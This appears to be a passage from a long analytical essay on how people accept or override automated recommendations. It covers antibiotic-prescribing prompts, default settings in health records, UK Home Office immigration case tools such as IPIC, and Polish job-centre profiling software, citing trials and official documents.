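- Accountable justification. A clinician who ordered an antibiotic for an infection that didn't call for one had to type a reason, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record showed "No justification given". Cancelling the order made the request go away.
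- Suggested alternatives. The screen offered other treatments, with no need to explain anything.
- Peer comparison. Clinicians received emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best performers.

With accountable justification, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points, from 23% to 5%. But it also fell by 11 points in the control group, from 24% to 13%, so accountable justification accounts for only about 7 points of the drop. With peer comparison, the rate fell by about 5 points more than in the control group. Suggested alternatives had no statistically significant effect.

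The fall among the controls shows that a study without a control group could wrongly credit the reason box with the whole drop in inappropriate prescribing. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three methods, reported a drop from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year but could not link it to any of them. The education, clinicians' knowledge that they were in a study or a wider trend may have caused most of the drop.

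Doctors could also avoid the prompt by recording a different diagnosis for which an antibiotic is acceptable. The pilot showed no sign that they did this on a large scale, because antibiotic prescribing fell for the other respiratory diagnoses too.

The researchers then switched everything off and followed the practices for another year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports the rates below. (Those for the end of the trial are about a point higher than in the original results.)

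| Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing | End of trial | A year later | Gap to control at end | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% | – | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Accountable justification lost four-fifths of its advantage over the controls, partly because the controls kept improving, and what remained was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Peer comparison kept more than half of its advantage. According to Northwestern University, the researchers suggested that the peer comparison emails made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the box asking for a reason worked only as long as it kept appearing.

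The effects of peer comparison don't always last. In *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, a study of 29 practices, antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during a programme of education and peer comparison, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, reversing nearly half of the improvement.

If the reason box had taught doctors when antibiotics are useless, they should have kept prescribing fewer of them. The relapse suggests that the box worked by adding friction. That was enough here, because the prompt appeared only for infections that antibiotics don't help, so few of the overrides it discouraged can have been good ones. Like the New York police order, the prompt applied to a practice that was of little use in most cases.

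### Why one reason box worked

The antibiotic prompt and the Saudi menu both asked clinicians to explain an override, but they plausibly differed in who would read the explanation. An antibiotic justification sat in the patient's record, where a colleague or the patient might see it, and leaving it blank was visible too. Staff at the Saudi hospitals entered thousands of nonsense strings, so they probably didn't expect anyone to look. The police officers in Mummolo's study also took their written reasons more seriously because a supervisor would receive them. But attention from a colleague isn't always enough. It wasn't at the New York hospital, where a physician contacted everyone who ignored the soft stop.

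The frequency of warnings probably matters as much. At the hospital where doctors overrode 92% of interaction warnings, there was about one warning for every 13 drug orders. In Strom's near-hard stop trial, the researchers analysed 342 warnings among nearly 2,000 clinicians over six months, so most clinicians never saw one. Clinicians can think about warnings that are this rare. According to International Business Times, Strom said that prescribers get "alert sick" because hospital systems produce so many warnings, very few of them about interactions known to matter.

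AHRQ cites a review of 17 studies in which between 8% and 83% of warnings were clinically relevant. If only 8% are relevant, a doctor who dismisses every warning unread will be right 92 times in 100, and reading them all means 92 wasted interruptions for 8 useful ones. The same habit of dismissing every warning would be wrong 83 times in 100 at the top of the range.

Even when 92% of warnings can rightly be dismissed, dismissing them all can do more harm than obeying them all, because the two mistakes rarely matter equally. Suppose that ignoring a real hazard does 20 units of harm and needlessly changing a prescription does one. Over 100 warnings, dismissing them all then does 8 × 20 = 160 units of harm, while obeying them all does 92. The two totals are equal when ignoring a real hazard is 92/8 = 11.5 times as harmful as a needless change. So a warning about a dangerous combination may deserve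 attention even if it is usually wrong, and doctors who have learned to click past everything after hundreds of trivial warnings will miss it.

A medically correct warning can still be irrelevant. Pharmacists in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* checked 647 warnings, nearly all marked as severe, and rated the content of 83% as appropriate. The rest included 28 warnings about products with only tiny amounts of potassium.

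Warnings tend to be more accurate when they use information about the individual patient. In one comparison that AHRQ describes, software that did this produced 93% fewer warnings than a competing product on the same patients and was better at identifying real problems.

Doctors also seem to be more selective with warnings of this kind. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 37% of these warnings, well below the usual range. The rate was 39% for patients with moderately slow breakdown and 30% for those with the slowest. Clinicians overrode 60% of warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, and about 4% when the patient had not. They were evidently not overriding warnings at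 random, although past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for that patient.

No trial has separated these explanations. Meeker and colleagues had no group whose typed reasons stayed hidden, so the effect could have come from the effort of typing rather than from knowing that others could read the reasons. The Saudi hospitals and the American practices also differed in many ways besides their reason boxes. Being observed may matter, since the emails added no work when clinicians prescribed and did almost as well as the prompt.

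### Changing the preset answer

Defaults require even less effort from doctors than a reason box, and they have had some of the largest effects in hospital prescribing. The University of Pennsylvania's hospitals tried two ways of getting doctors to prescribe generic drugs, the cheaper equivalents of brand-name drugs. First they changed the display so that a doctor who searched for a brand saw only generic versions and had to click another tab to find the brand. This raised generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points, according to *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016).

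In November 2014, Penn Medicine added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written". Unless the doctor ticked it, the patient got the generic version, even if the doctor had chosen the brand name. Penn Medicine reports that the generic share of drugs used in ten common conditions rose immediately from 75% to more than 98%. The study had no control group, but a gradual trend is unlikely to produce a jump of that size.

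About 25 in 100 prescriptions were for a brand before the change, and about 2 in 100 were afterwards. Ticking a box takes only a second, so most doctors who had prescribed brands apparently either barely cared which version the patient got or had typed a familiar name without thinking. Some may not have noticed that the software was now substituting another product. The 2% override rate therefore doesn't mean that doctors considered the generic and agreed with it in the other 98% of cases.

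Doctors used the box when they saw a reason to. They insisted on the brand 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid medicine whose hormone levels Penn Medicine describes as different from those of the generic. The default left doctors free to override it and mostly removed choices they had little reason to make.

A study of a later change at the same university included a comparison drug. In November 2022 the university's primary care software began setting prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days by default. Longer prescriptions mean fewer trips to the pharmacy and fewer chances to run out. Mehta, Fanaroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, found that the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The increase was 20.3 percentage points relative to the trend for levothyroxine (generic Synthroid),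 whose default had not changed.

The default also narrowed racial and ethnic gaps. Black patients had been less likely than white patients to get a 90-day supply, but afterwards the two groups were equally likely to. The gap for Hispanic patients shrank from 19.9 percentage points to 6.9. Judges in Kentucky had applied a uniform recommendation unevenly, perhaps because they still had to choose in each case, whereas the preset box applied to every patient unless a doctor changed it. About 8% of prescriptions were still for 30 days. Doctors changed the drug or its strength within 90 days about as often as before, so the longer supply does not seem to have kept more patients on the wrong drug or strength. The study did not measure whether patients took more of their pills.

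Many doctors accepted the preset answer without much thought, which did little harm because generic drugs and longer statin prescriptions suit most patients. A wrong default would influence those doctors just as much. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of such changes in hospitals, describes a change designed to make doctors order a platelet count after a blood transfusion. They ordered it for 7% of patients before the change and 59.4% after it. When the researchers restored the old setting, the figure fell to 7.5%.

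## Immigration enforcement in the United Kingdom: reasons required only for rejection

Immigration staff at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, can accept a recommendation from its case-selection software without giving a reason, but must give one to reject it. The antibiotic prompt in Boston and Los Angeles put a similar burden on doctors, and researchers could measure its effect against a control group. The evidence on the Home Office software consists mostly of staff manuals, replies to freedom of information requests and the department's own evaluation of a pilot.

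The software is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office has used it widely since 2019–20 without specifically telling people that it processes their cases, according to a Guardian investigation reported by EIN, an information service on immigration law.

The *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, records how the Home Office described the tool during a dispute over disclosure. IPIC uses "business rules" that include or exclude people who meet certain conditions. Each rule starts with the widest possible pool of records, managers narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the software ranks the remaining cases by priority. According to the Home Office, the software was not trained on data and does no profiling.

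IPIC recommends a next step to consider in someone's case, and the Home Office keeps the full list of steps secret. It told the ICO that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up next, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. Privacy International, the campaign group behind the dispute, suspects a larger role. *Automating the hostile environment*, its report, says that training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens residence rights. The two accounts may be compatible, since software can propose reviewing a person's bail conditions without proposing what they should be. The ICO did not accept that the training guide showed a broader use than the Home Office had described.

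### From recommendation to action

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for the teams that deal with people who must report regularly to the immigration authorities, gives the clearest account of the procedure. An official picks a region, a type of action and a range of reporting dates, and can filter by nationality or reporting centre. The screen lists the recommended cases, and the official opens them from the top. Before deciding, the official must read IPIC's pages on the person and the person's record in the main casework system, Atlas or the older CID, paying particular attention to the notes.

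The official then has three choices.

| Choice | Explanation required | What else the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | Confirms, and books the action in Atlas |
| Reject | At least one reason ticked from a list | Confirms that Atlas is up to date |
| Place on hold | One reason ticked from a list | Confirms that Atlas is up to date |

An official who finds no suitable reason listed for rejecting a recommendation must tick "reason not listed" and explain. But the text box is marked optional, so the software may let officials leave it blank. The Home Office calls it "desirable" to add detail whichever reason the official ticks.

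Officials using IPIC can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but they must give one to reject it or to choose the hold option. This means an official who is unsure and wants to wait for a medical report, for example, must also give a reason. Most discussion of IPIC compares only acceptance and rejection.

It isn't free, though. Ticking "accept" does not by itself set anything in motion, and the official still has to book the action in Atlas. The housing office rule, 2p − 1 > c, treated acceptance as costless. If rejecting costs the official r and accepting costs a, the official rejects when

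2p − 1 > r − a,

where p is again the probability that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose ticking a reason costs 0.1 and booking an action costs 0.3. The official then rejects anything more than 40% likely to be wrong, so the procedure as a whole favours rejection. But if managers give staff credit for the actions they book, and the credit is worth 0.4, accepting brings a net gain of 0.1. The cut-off then rises to 60%. We can't tell from the reason box alone which way the whole job leans.

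Under several sets of rules, staff can also change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. Privacy International presents this as another push towards accepting, and it does allow more time for a rejection to become an acceptance than the reverse. But it could also make hesitant officials more willing to reject a case, because they know they can undo the rejection. An acceptance that can no longer be changed in IPIC is not necessarily final for the person concerned, because the action itself depends on the entry in Atlas.

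### What the pilot found

The Home Office evaluated its pilot and found that staff accepted a higher share of cases than under the earlier process. It also found that staff who rejected a recommendation often selected "not listed" as their reason.

Higher acceptance could result from rubber-stamping or from better recommendations. The Home Office introduced the rules to save staff from searching for the next suitable case, and if the rules pick more suitable cases than staff used to find by hand, careful reviewers will accept more of them. The pilot compared an old procedure with a new one that differed in both the selection of cases and the screen for reviewing them, so it can't isolate the effect of the reason requirement. Isolating that effect would require two groups of staff who saw the same recommendations, with only one group having to explain rejections.

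The use of "not listed" is a little more informative. An official who only wanted to get past the question could tick the first plausible reason, as staff in the Saudi hospitals seem to have done with "physician approved override". Choosing "not listed" was supposed to take more work because it required an explanation. If officials did write explanations, many of them were willing to take trouble over a rejection, but leaving the box blank would have been as quick as ticking a listed reason.

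Either way, heavy use of the "not listed" option weakens one of the Home Office's arguments for requiring reasons, which is that they help it find faults in the rules. A reason such as "medical barrier", given repeatedly, would show the people who maintain a rule what to fix, but "not listed" shows them only that their menu is incomplete, unless someone reads the accompanying text.

Reasons for rejection can also reveal only the faults that staff noticed. An official who accepts a bad recommendation leaves no explanation to check, and people whom the rules wrongly left out never appear on the list. The Home Office told the ICO that once a year it separately examines a random sample of data from a feature or business rule, which could find some of these errors. How much this can show depends on the sample size. Finding no errors in 300 recommendations would support an error rate below about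 1%, but finding none in 30 would support only a rate below about 10%.

### Documents and inferences

Privacy International infers from the tool's design that officials will rubber-stamp its recommendations. The organisation asks what would stop officials who face "punishing targets and casework backlogs" from doing so, since it takes much less work to accept a recommendation than "to look critically at a recommendation and reject it".

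The documents show that officials must give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. However, ticking a reason takes a few seconds, while reading someone's Atlas notes to review the case critically might take ten minutes. An official who skips the notes to get through a backlog would probably skip them even if IPIC didn't require reasons. So I think the shortage of time is the more serious part of Privacy International's argument, but the manuals offer no evidence for it. They cover what staff should read, not how long staff have or whether they read it.

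The Home Office's defence has similar gaps. It told the ICO that it sets no targets for levels of acceptance or rejection, that a member of staff considers every recommendation, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. The lack of an acceptance target rules out one strong form of pressure, but there could still be targets for the number of cases officials process or the number of actions booked, and a target for booked actions would indirectly reward acceptance.

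Under the 2023 guide, an official who has decided that an action is not appropriate "can reject the case", which permits rejection but does not encourage it. The ICO nevertheless accepted the Home Office's description, citing the redacted guides. It was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, so it did not need to find out how carefully staff review cases.

Even careful reading may not catch errors in the records themselves. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which immigration records contained the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. If IPIC draws on the same records that the official consults in Atlas, an error will appear in both systems. The official may then read everything carefully, find no discrepancy, and accept a recommendation based on someone else's history.

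### Ankle tags and a recommendation that could not be made

A second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT), is more obviously one-sided. It produces recommendations for periodic reviews of people who wear a GPS ankle tag as a condition of immigration bail, which lets them live in the community while the Home Office deals with their case. The tool could recommend keeping someone on a tag or moving them to a less intrusive form of monitoring, but it could not recommend ending monitoring altogether.

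An official who thought monitoring should stop therefore had to reach that conclusion without support from the tool, which is different from disagreeing with a tool that could have recommended either outcome. Officials using IPIC can reject the action it proposes, but in a tag review, an official who rejected the recommendation to keep the tag could still be left choosing between kinds of monitoring.

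The quality checks were also one-sided, because checkers could send back only decisions to relax monitoring. They could not correct a decision that wrongly left someone on a tag, and an official risked no penalty from them by keeping the tag on. In terms of the housing office rule, suppose that having a decision sent back carries a penalty of 0.5 for the official. If checkers returned one relaxation in five, the expected penalty would be only 0.1, and the official would still relax monitoring whenever the case for doing so was more than 55% likely to be right. If they returned every one, the cut-off would be 75%.

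Counting how often officials withdrew monitoring would give an incomplete override rate. The tool could not recommend withdrawal, so every withdrawal was an override, assuming that the tool made a recommendation in each review. But the count would miss any cases in which officials kept someone on a tag when the tool recommended lighter monitoring, or the reverse.

If officials withdrew monitoring in only 1% of reviews, the tool might not be the main reason. UK law generally requires the Home Office to monitor people on immigration bail who face deportation, unless monitoring would be impractical or would breach their human rights. For much of this group, an official would need a legal ground to end monitoring, whatever the software recommended. We couldn't tell whether 1% was too low without knowing how many people had such a ground. A fair test would have independent reviewers judge a sample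 of the cases in which monitoring continued, since the quality checks could not send those cases back.

In a case that did not involve this tool, the ICO (2024) issued the Home Office with an enforcement notice in March 2024 because the department had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a pilot that tagged up to 600 migrants. Privacy International had raised the matter. Its *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* reports that the Home Office has since stopped tagging people who arrived by small boat and other irregular routes, but can still access the data it collected. Privacy International also sees the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act of December 2025 as a step towards making electronic monitoring routine.

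### The colour-coded visa tool

The Home Office had already faced a dispute over whether a rating influenced decisions or only organised work. Its "streaming" tool sorted visa applications into green, amber and red by supposed risk, using nationality as one factor. The department maintained that the colour determined how an application was handled, and that an official still decided it on its merits.

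The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the streaming tool in court with the legal group Foxglove. EIN reports that JCWI planned to compare the tool to the screening of travellers at Prague Airport, where British officers had treated Roma less favourably than others. The House of Lords ruled that screening unlawful in 2004. The Home Office withdrew the tool in 2020 before a court could rule, so no court decided how far the colours had influenced officials.

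Inspectors of the visa offices found that managers reviewed decisions that went against the colour rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a visa for a red one. Officials who refused a red application did not face this review.

The visa reviews resemble the reason box in IPIC, except that a manager looks at the decision, which probably influences an official more than having to tick a reason in a list. The tag checks only made leniency harder, whereas the visa reviews made it harder both to be lenient with a red application and to be strict with a green one. For applicants from countries that the tool rated as risky, the effect was the same as a check on leniency alone.

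If managers can read only 50 files out of 1,000, and decisions against the rating are wrong more often than the others, managers will find the most mistakes per hour by reading those decisions first. But officials learn which files managers read. An official who is unsure about an application rated red can avoid review by refusing it, and the refusal then seems to confirm the rating. JCWI and Foxglove argued that the tool had this kind of feedback loop, because past refusals helped determine which nationalities counted as risky.

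Managers could easily have remedied this by also reviewing a random sample of decisions that followed the colour. Even if only 10 of the 50 files had come from that sample, officials could no longer have been certain of avoiding review by agreeing with the colour.

### Would it help to demand reasons for acceptance?

If requiring reasons only for rejection encourages officials to rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations, the obvious fix is to require reasons for acceptance too. In the rule above, equal paperwork for both choices cancels out, so the official again rejects any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people review more carefully when they are accountable for all their decisions, or when accepting takes longer.

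Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers counted how often students missed a problem the aid had not flagged and how often they followed the aid when more reliable instruments contradicted it. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these mistakes than other students.

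Accepting an IPIC recommendation that the Atlas notes contradict would be a mistake of the second kind. However, the students were held accountable for their performance whether or not they agreed with the aid, while IPIC officials have to give a reason only when they reject a recommendation, which they do by ticking a box.

The timing and the audience probably matter as well. In a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that it makes people think harder mainly when they learn about it before they form an opinion, and when they don't know what the audience wants to hear. Otherwise people tend to say what they expect the audience to like, or to defend what they have already decided. IPIC asks for a reason after the official has clicked "reject", and the official gives it to the organisation that wrote the rule. (Staff who have used the tool for a week will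 of course know that the question is coming.)

Slowing people down before they accept a recommendation can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion to appear, or click to ask for it. These participants followed fewer of the wrong suggestions, but still followed many. The most helpful designs were also the least liked, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

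The most natural of these designs would be difficult to copy in IPIC. Immigration officials open a case because the software has recommended it, so the recommendation can't be hidden from them the way a computer's choice of ingredient can be hidden from a cook until the cook has picked one. The Home Office could instead mix in some cases that its rules had not selected, without telling staff which ones, and have officials decide whether the action suited each person. If officials accepted the extra cases about as often as the real recommendations, that would be strong evidence of rubber-stamping.

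The trial by Tao and colleagues comes closest to the proposed repair, because one group of students had to write a reason for every decision. If the acceptance rates from that trial, in which half of the suggestions were flawed, held for a tool that was wrong in only 50 of 1,000 cases, the results would look like this:

| Per 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong | Overrides | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overridden |
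|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 198 | 18 | 181 |
| Reasons for every decision | 163 | 30 | 133 |

Reviewers who give reasons for every decision would override less often and still catch more errors. The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. People would surely behave differently if only one case in twenty were flawed, so the numbers don't predict what would happen at the Home Office. But they show why the higher acceptance rate in the IPIC pilot isn't enough to tell whether review got worse.

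None of these experiments included a group that had to explain only its rejections. They support requiring reasons for both acceptance and rejection, or making acceptance slower, but they don't show that requiring reasons only for rejection is worse than requiring none. The randomised antibiotic trial, which is better evidence on that point, showed that a one-sided requirement can discourage overrides, though in that case mostly bad ones. It is unknown whether IPIC's rules are right as often as the prescribing guidelines, and ticking an item on a list is also less trouble than typing a sentence in a patient's record.

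The missing experiment could randomly assign officials to explain nothing, only rejections, only acceptances, or both, and include test cases with known answers. If Privacy International is right, officials who explain only rejections will accept more wrong recommendations than those who explain nothing. If they instead accept the same number of wrong recommendations and reject fewer sound ones, the requirement is working as its defenders hope.

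Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as rejections would take staff time. If each reason takes a minute to write, a team that accepts 300 recommendations a week would spend five hours explaining its acceptances, and with a fixed workload it may spend less time reading the notes. Staff could also paste the same sentence under every acceptance. One compromise is to require reasons for a random tenth of acceptances, which would take the same team half an hour a week.

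### The complaint and the meaning of "meaningful"

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about both tools. In its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group objects to what it calls "design nudges" that lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It also objects to unclear guidance, the amount of data the tools use and how little migrants learn about them. It alleges that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making decisions solely by automated means, in breach of Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation.

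Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on any unlawful use of the tools by the Home Office. Privacy International's account of the case lists no outcome.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced the old Article 22, which, with a few exceptions, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The new rules took effect in early 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

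The new law supports Privacy International's argument by making explicit that a person who merely clicks "accept" may not count as meaningful human involvement. But it also permits most solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A finding that officials rubber-stamp recommendations would therefore often require the Home Office to provide these safeguards, but would not in itself make the decisions unlawful.

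The rules remain stricter where a decision relies on especially sensitive data. Privacy International says that the tools process such data, including information on health and vulnerability, so this could be the most important part of the complaint.

The Home Office can argue that if IPIC only suggests whose file to open next, accepting a suggestion may not be a significant decision about anyone. That would avoid the question of how carefully staff review cases. The argument is plausible when staff use the list to plan the week's work, but it gets weaker the more often an accepted recommendation leads straight to a booked action with no further thought. The EU's top court was not persuaded by a similar distinction in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, though that judgment does not bind British courts. The argument hardly applies to the tag reviews, since whether someone continues to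 wear a GPS tag plainly affects that person.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed human review in a report on AI published on 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. It also recommends a new AI law, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but the government is not obliged to adopt any of these.

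Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need real permission to act on their own judgement, and the practical power to do so in the time available. IPIC officials have that permission. The Home Office could check whether they have enough time by using records it may well already hold, such as how long officials keep a case open before accepting the recommendation and whether they open the Atlas notes first.

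## Job centres in Poland: overrides in fewer than one case in a hundred

Polish job centres made it harder to reject a recommendation than the Home Office does. From May 2014 to June 2019, counsellors who disagreed with the centres' profiling software had to type a justification rather than tick a listed reason, and the labour ministry could see that they had changed the result. By the ministry's count, counsellors changed the result in only 0.58% of cases in the tool's first months.

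The software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined the help a job centre could offer them. Poland's constitutional court noted that the law required job centres to set a profile immediately after registration. But the law did not explain who belonged in which profile. The ministry kept the questions and the scoring secret until a digital rights group, the Panoptykon Foundation, won access to them in court in 2016.

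### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Two sociologists at the University of Warsaw, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, have done most of the research on the tool. Their paper *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* examines the questionnaire and its scoring. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from registration data such as age, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the unemployed person the other 16 questions and ticked the preset answers that fitted best.

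Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, up to a maximum total of 155, and a higher total meant lower "employability". People with no more than lower-secondary education got 8 points, those out of work for two years or more got 6, and all women got 1. Attitudes also counted, with 4 points for registering mainly to get health insurance and 7 for expecting the job centre to find the work.

| Profile | Points | Help available | 
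|---|---|---|
| I | 0–22 | Mainly job placement, with training or a business subsidy in justified cases |
| II | 23–59 | The full range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs |
| III | 60–155 | No regular programmes, only outsourced services and two optional schemes that few offices ran |

About a third of unemployed people were in profile III, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that 300,000 to 400,000 people a year may have had trouble getting help as a result. But some people wanted to be in profile III, because they kept the free health insurance that comes with registering as unemployed and did not have to look for work.

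During development, the ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60% of people would fall into profile II and 20% into each of the others. It had not estimated anyone's chances of finding a job, so there was no error rate to compare with the override rate, and we can't tell how many profiles a careful counsellor should have changed.

### How a counsellor changed a profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe the override procedure in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Once the counsellor had completed the questionnaire, the software proposed a profile. The counsellor could accept it without explanation or choose another and type a justification into the system. A warning highlighted in green reminded the counsellor that the system recorded every profile change. The ministry could see these changes and might question them later. The procedure they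 describe did not include supervisor approval.

In its handbook for job centres, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a "discrepancy" between a person's attitude and answers. This rule mainly guards against dishonest claimants. It is much less useful to a counsellor who believes the answers but thinks the scoring is wrong.

It was hard for unemployed people to point out mistakes. The ministry feared that they would cheat, so it advised counsellors to hide the preset answers from them. This meant they couldn't check what the counsellor had ticked. Some did not know that the interview was for profiling, or which profile they had received. Unemployed people also had no right of appeal. A job centre could set a new profile if a person's circumstances changed, but that did not help someone whose original profile was wrong.

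### What the 0.58% counts

The override rate of 0.58% is the share of all profiling cases in roughly the first six months that counsellors changed, whether the change gave people access to help or removed it. A note in the sociologists' later paper refers to "the first years", but the ministry report it cites covers 2014. A later figure for corrections is below 4%, so the rate may have risen after 2014. Even at 4%, counsellors would have accepted 24 recommendations for every one they changed.

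Overrides were rare, but many counsellors knew how to make them, since almost half (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each was profiled once, an override rate of 0.58% works out at an average of about 1.4 overrides per counsellor, or fewer than three per counsellor who made any.

Override rates may also have varied between offices. If overrides had been spread at random over counsellors with equal caseloads, about three-quarters of counsellors would have made at least one. The actual share was much lower, so some counsellors, and perhaps whole offices, seem to have avoided overriding. Uneven caseloads could explain part of the gap. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, also reports that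 some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

### Why counsellors accepted so much

Counsellors had mixed feelings about the tool but rarely overrode it. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to find out why. It concludes that counsellors' reluctance to override it depended on policy and on how offices were organised, and that some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it.

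*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) developed this into a framework for studying how frontline staff oversee automated decisions. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on a machine. The article uses a mixed-methods study of the Polish tool to identify four other kinds of influence, from policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. Among the details above, the ministry's monitoring is probably a policy influence, a manager's ban an organisational one, a counsellor's sense of responsibility for the decision a professional one, and the green warning a technological one.

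The framework groups the influences on overriding but does not measure how strong each one is. No group of offices used the same software without requiring staff to type a justification, so the influences can be ranked only by how directly the evidence links each one to overriding.

Fear of scrutiny is the best-supported explanation for how rarely counsellors overrode the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say counsellors were reluctant partly because the ministry might check their decisions, and the software reminded them that changes were logged just as they were about to make one. The EDPS says the managers who discouraged or banned overrides also feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A counsellor in such an office risked trouble with the boss as well as the ministry. Accepting a bad recommendation carried no comparable risk because it wasn't logged as a change.

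The second condition is lack of time, which is the best documented of the conditions in job centres but has a less direct link to overrides. According to ministry statistics from December 2014, the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. Soon after the launch, one short-staffed office was profiling 60 to 70 people a day.

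The researchers also describe writing the justification as time-consuming, but that alone can't explain so low a rate. If each justification took three minutes, a counsellor with 234 people would have needed about 35 minutes in total to justify overriding 5% of their profiles. The short interviews probably mattered more, because a counsellor who has known someone for five minutes will seldom have good grounds to disagree with the result. If so, removing the text box would have produced few extra overrides, and not all of those would have been good.

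Unclear guidance ranks third. The EDPS lists insufficient training and a lack of clear guidelines on when and how to override, and the handbook fits that description because it gives only one ground for overriding. But counsellors who didn't know when to override could just as easily have done so too often as too seldom. Vague rules discourage overrides mainly when someone may later ask for an explanation, so this point partly depends on the first.

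Agreement with the tool is the least supported general explanation for the low override rate. The ministry surveyed job centres in 2016, and Flaszyńska (2020) reports the results from the 327 that replied in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*. Of these, 44.6% said profiling did not help them target assistance better, and 21.4% found it hard to judge whether it did. About 80% wanted the rules changed.

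However, an office can dislike a system and still agree with most of its individual results. The most common complaint, from 88% of the offices, was that the list of help allowed under each profile was wrong, which moving one person to another profile would not have fixed.

Some counsellors also found profile III convenient. They might see people in that profile only twice a year, but people in profile II as often as once a week. One counsellor said of profile III, "I don't waste my time and I don't waste hers". Moving someone from III to II could therefore mean months of extra appointments on top of the typed justification. Offices also earned bonuses for getting people into work, so they had a reason to focus on the most promising candidates. A counsellor could therefore accept a profile III recommendation because it helped the office, whether or not it was right for the unemployed person.

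### Reaching a profile through the answers

A counsellor could also influence the profile before the software proposed it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors exercised much of their discretion in how they asked the questions and recorded the replies. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they knew the answer. They also had to interpret conditional replies. If someone was willing to commute three hours a day only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as readiness to commute.

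Other replies matched none of the listed answers. The question about what made it difficult to find work had 22 options, but none was homelessness or a criminal record, which people often mentioned. For a homeless person, one counsellor would tick "too much competition" if the problem seemed to be the lack of an address, or poor job-search skills if it seemed to be personal hygiene. Another looked for a related problem on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the score.

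The first two approaches may be honest attempts to fit a person's circumstances into the form. They become input adjustment when the counsellor picks an answer to get a particular profile. In the third approach, the counsellor starts from the profile they want, which they could also have obtained through an open override. The sociologists' later research confirms that some staff used such workarounds, and the section on lenders describes loan officers doing something similar.

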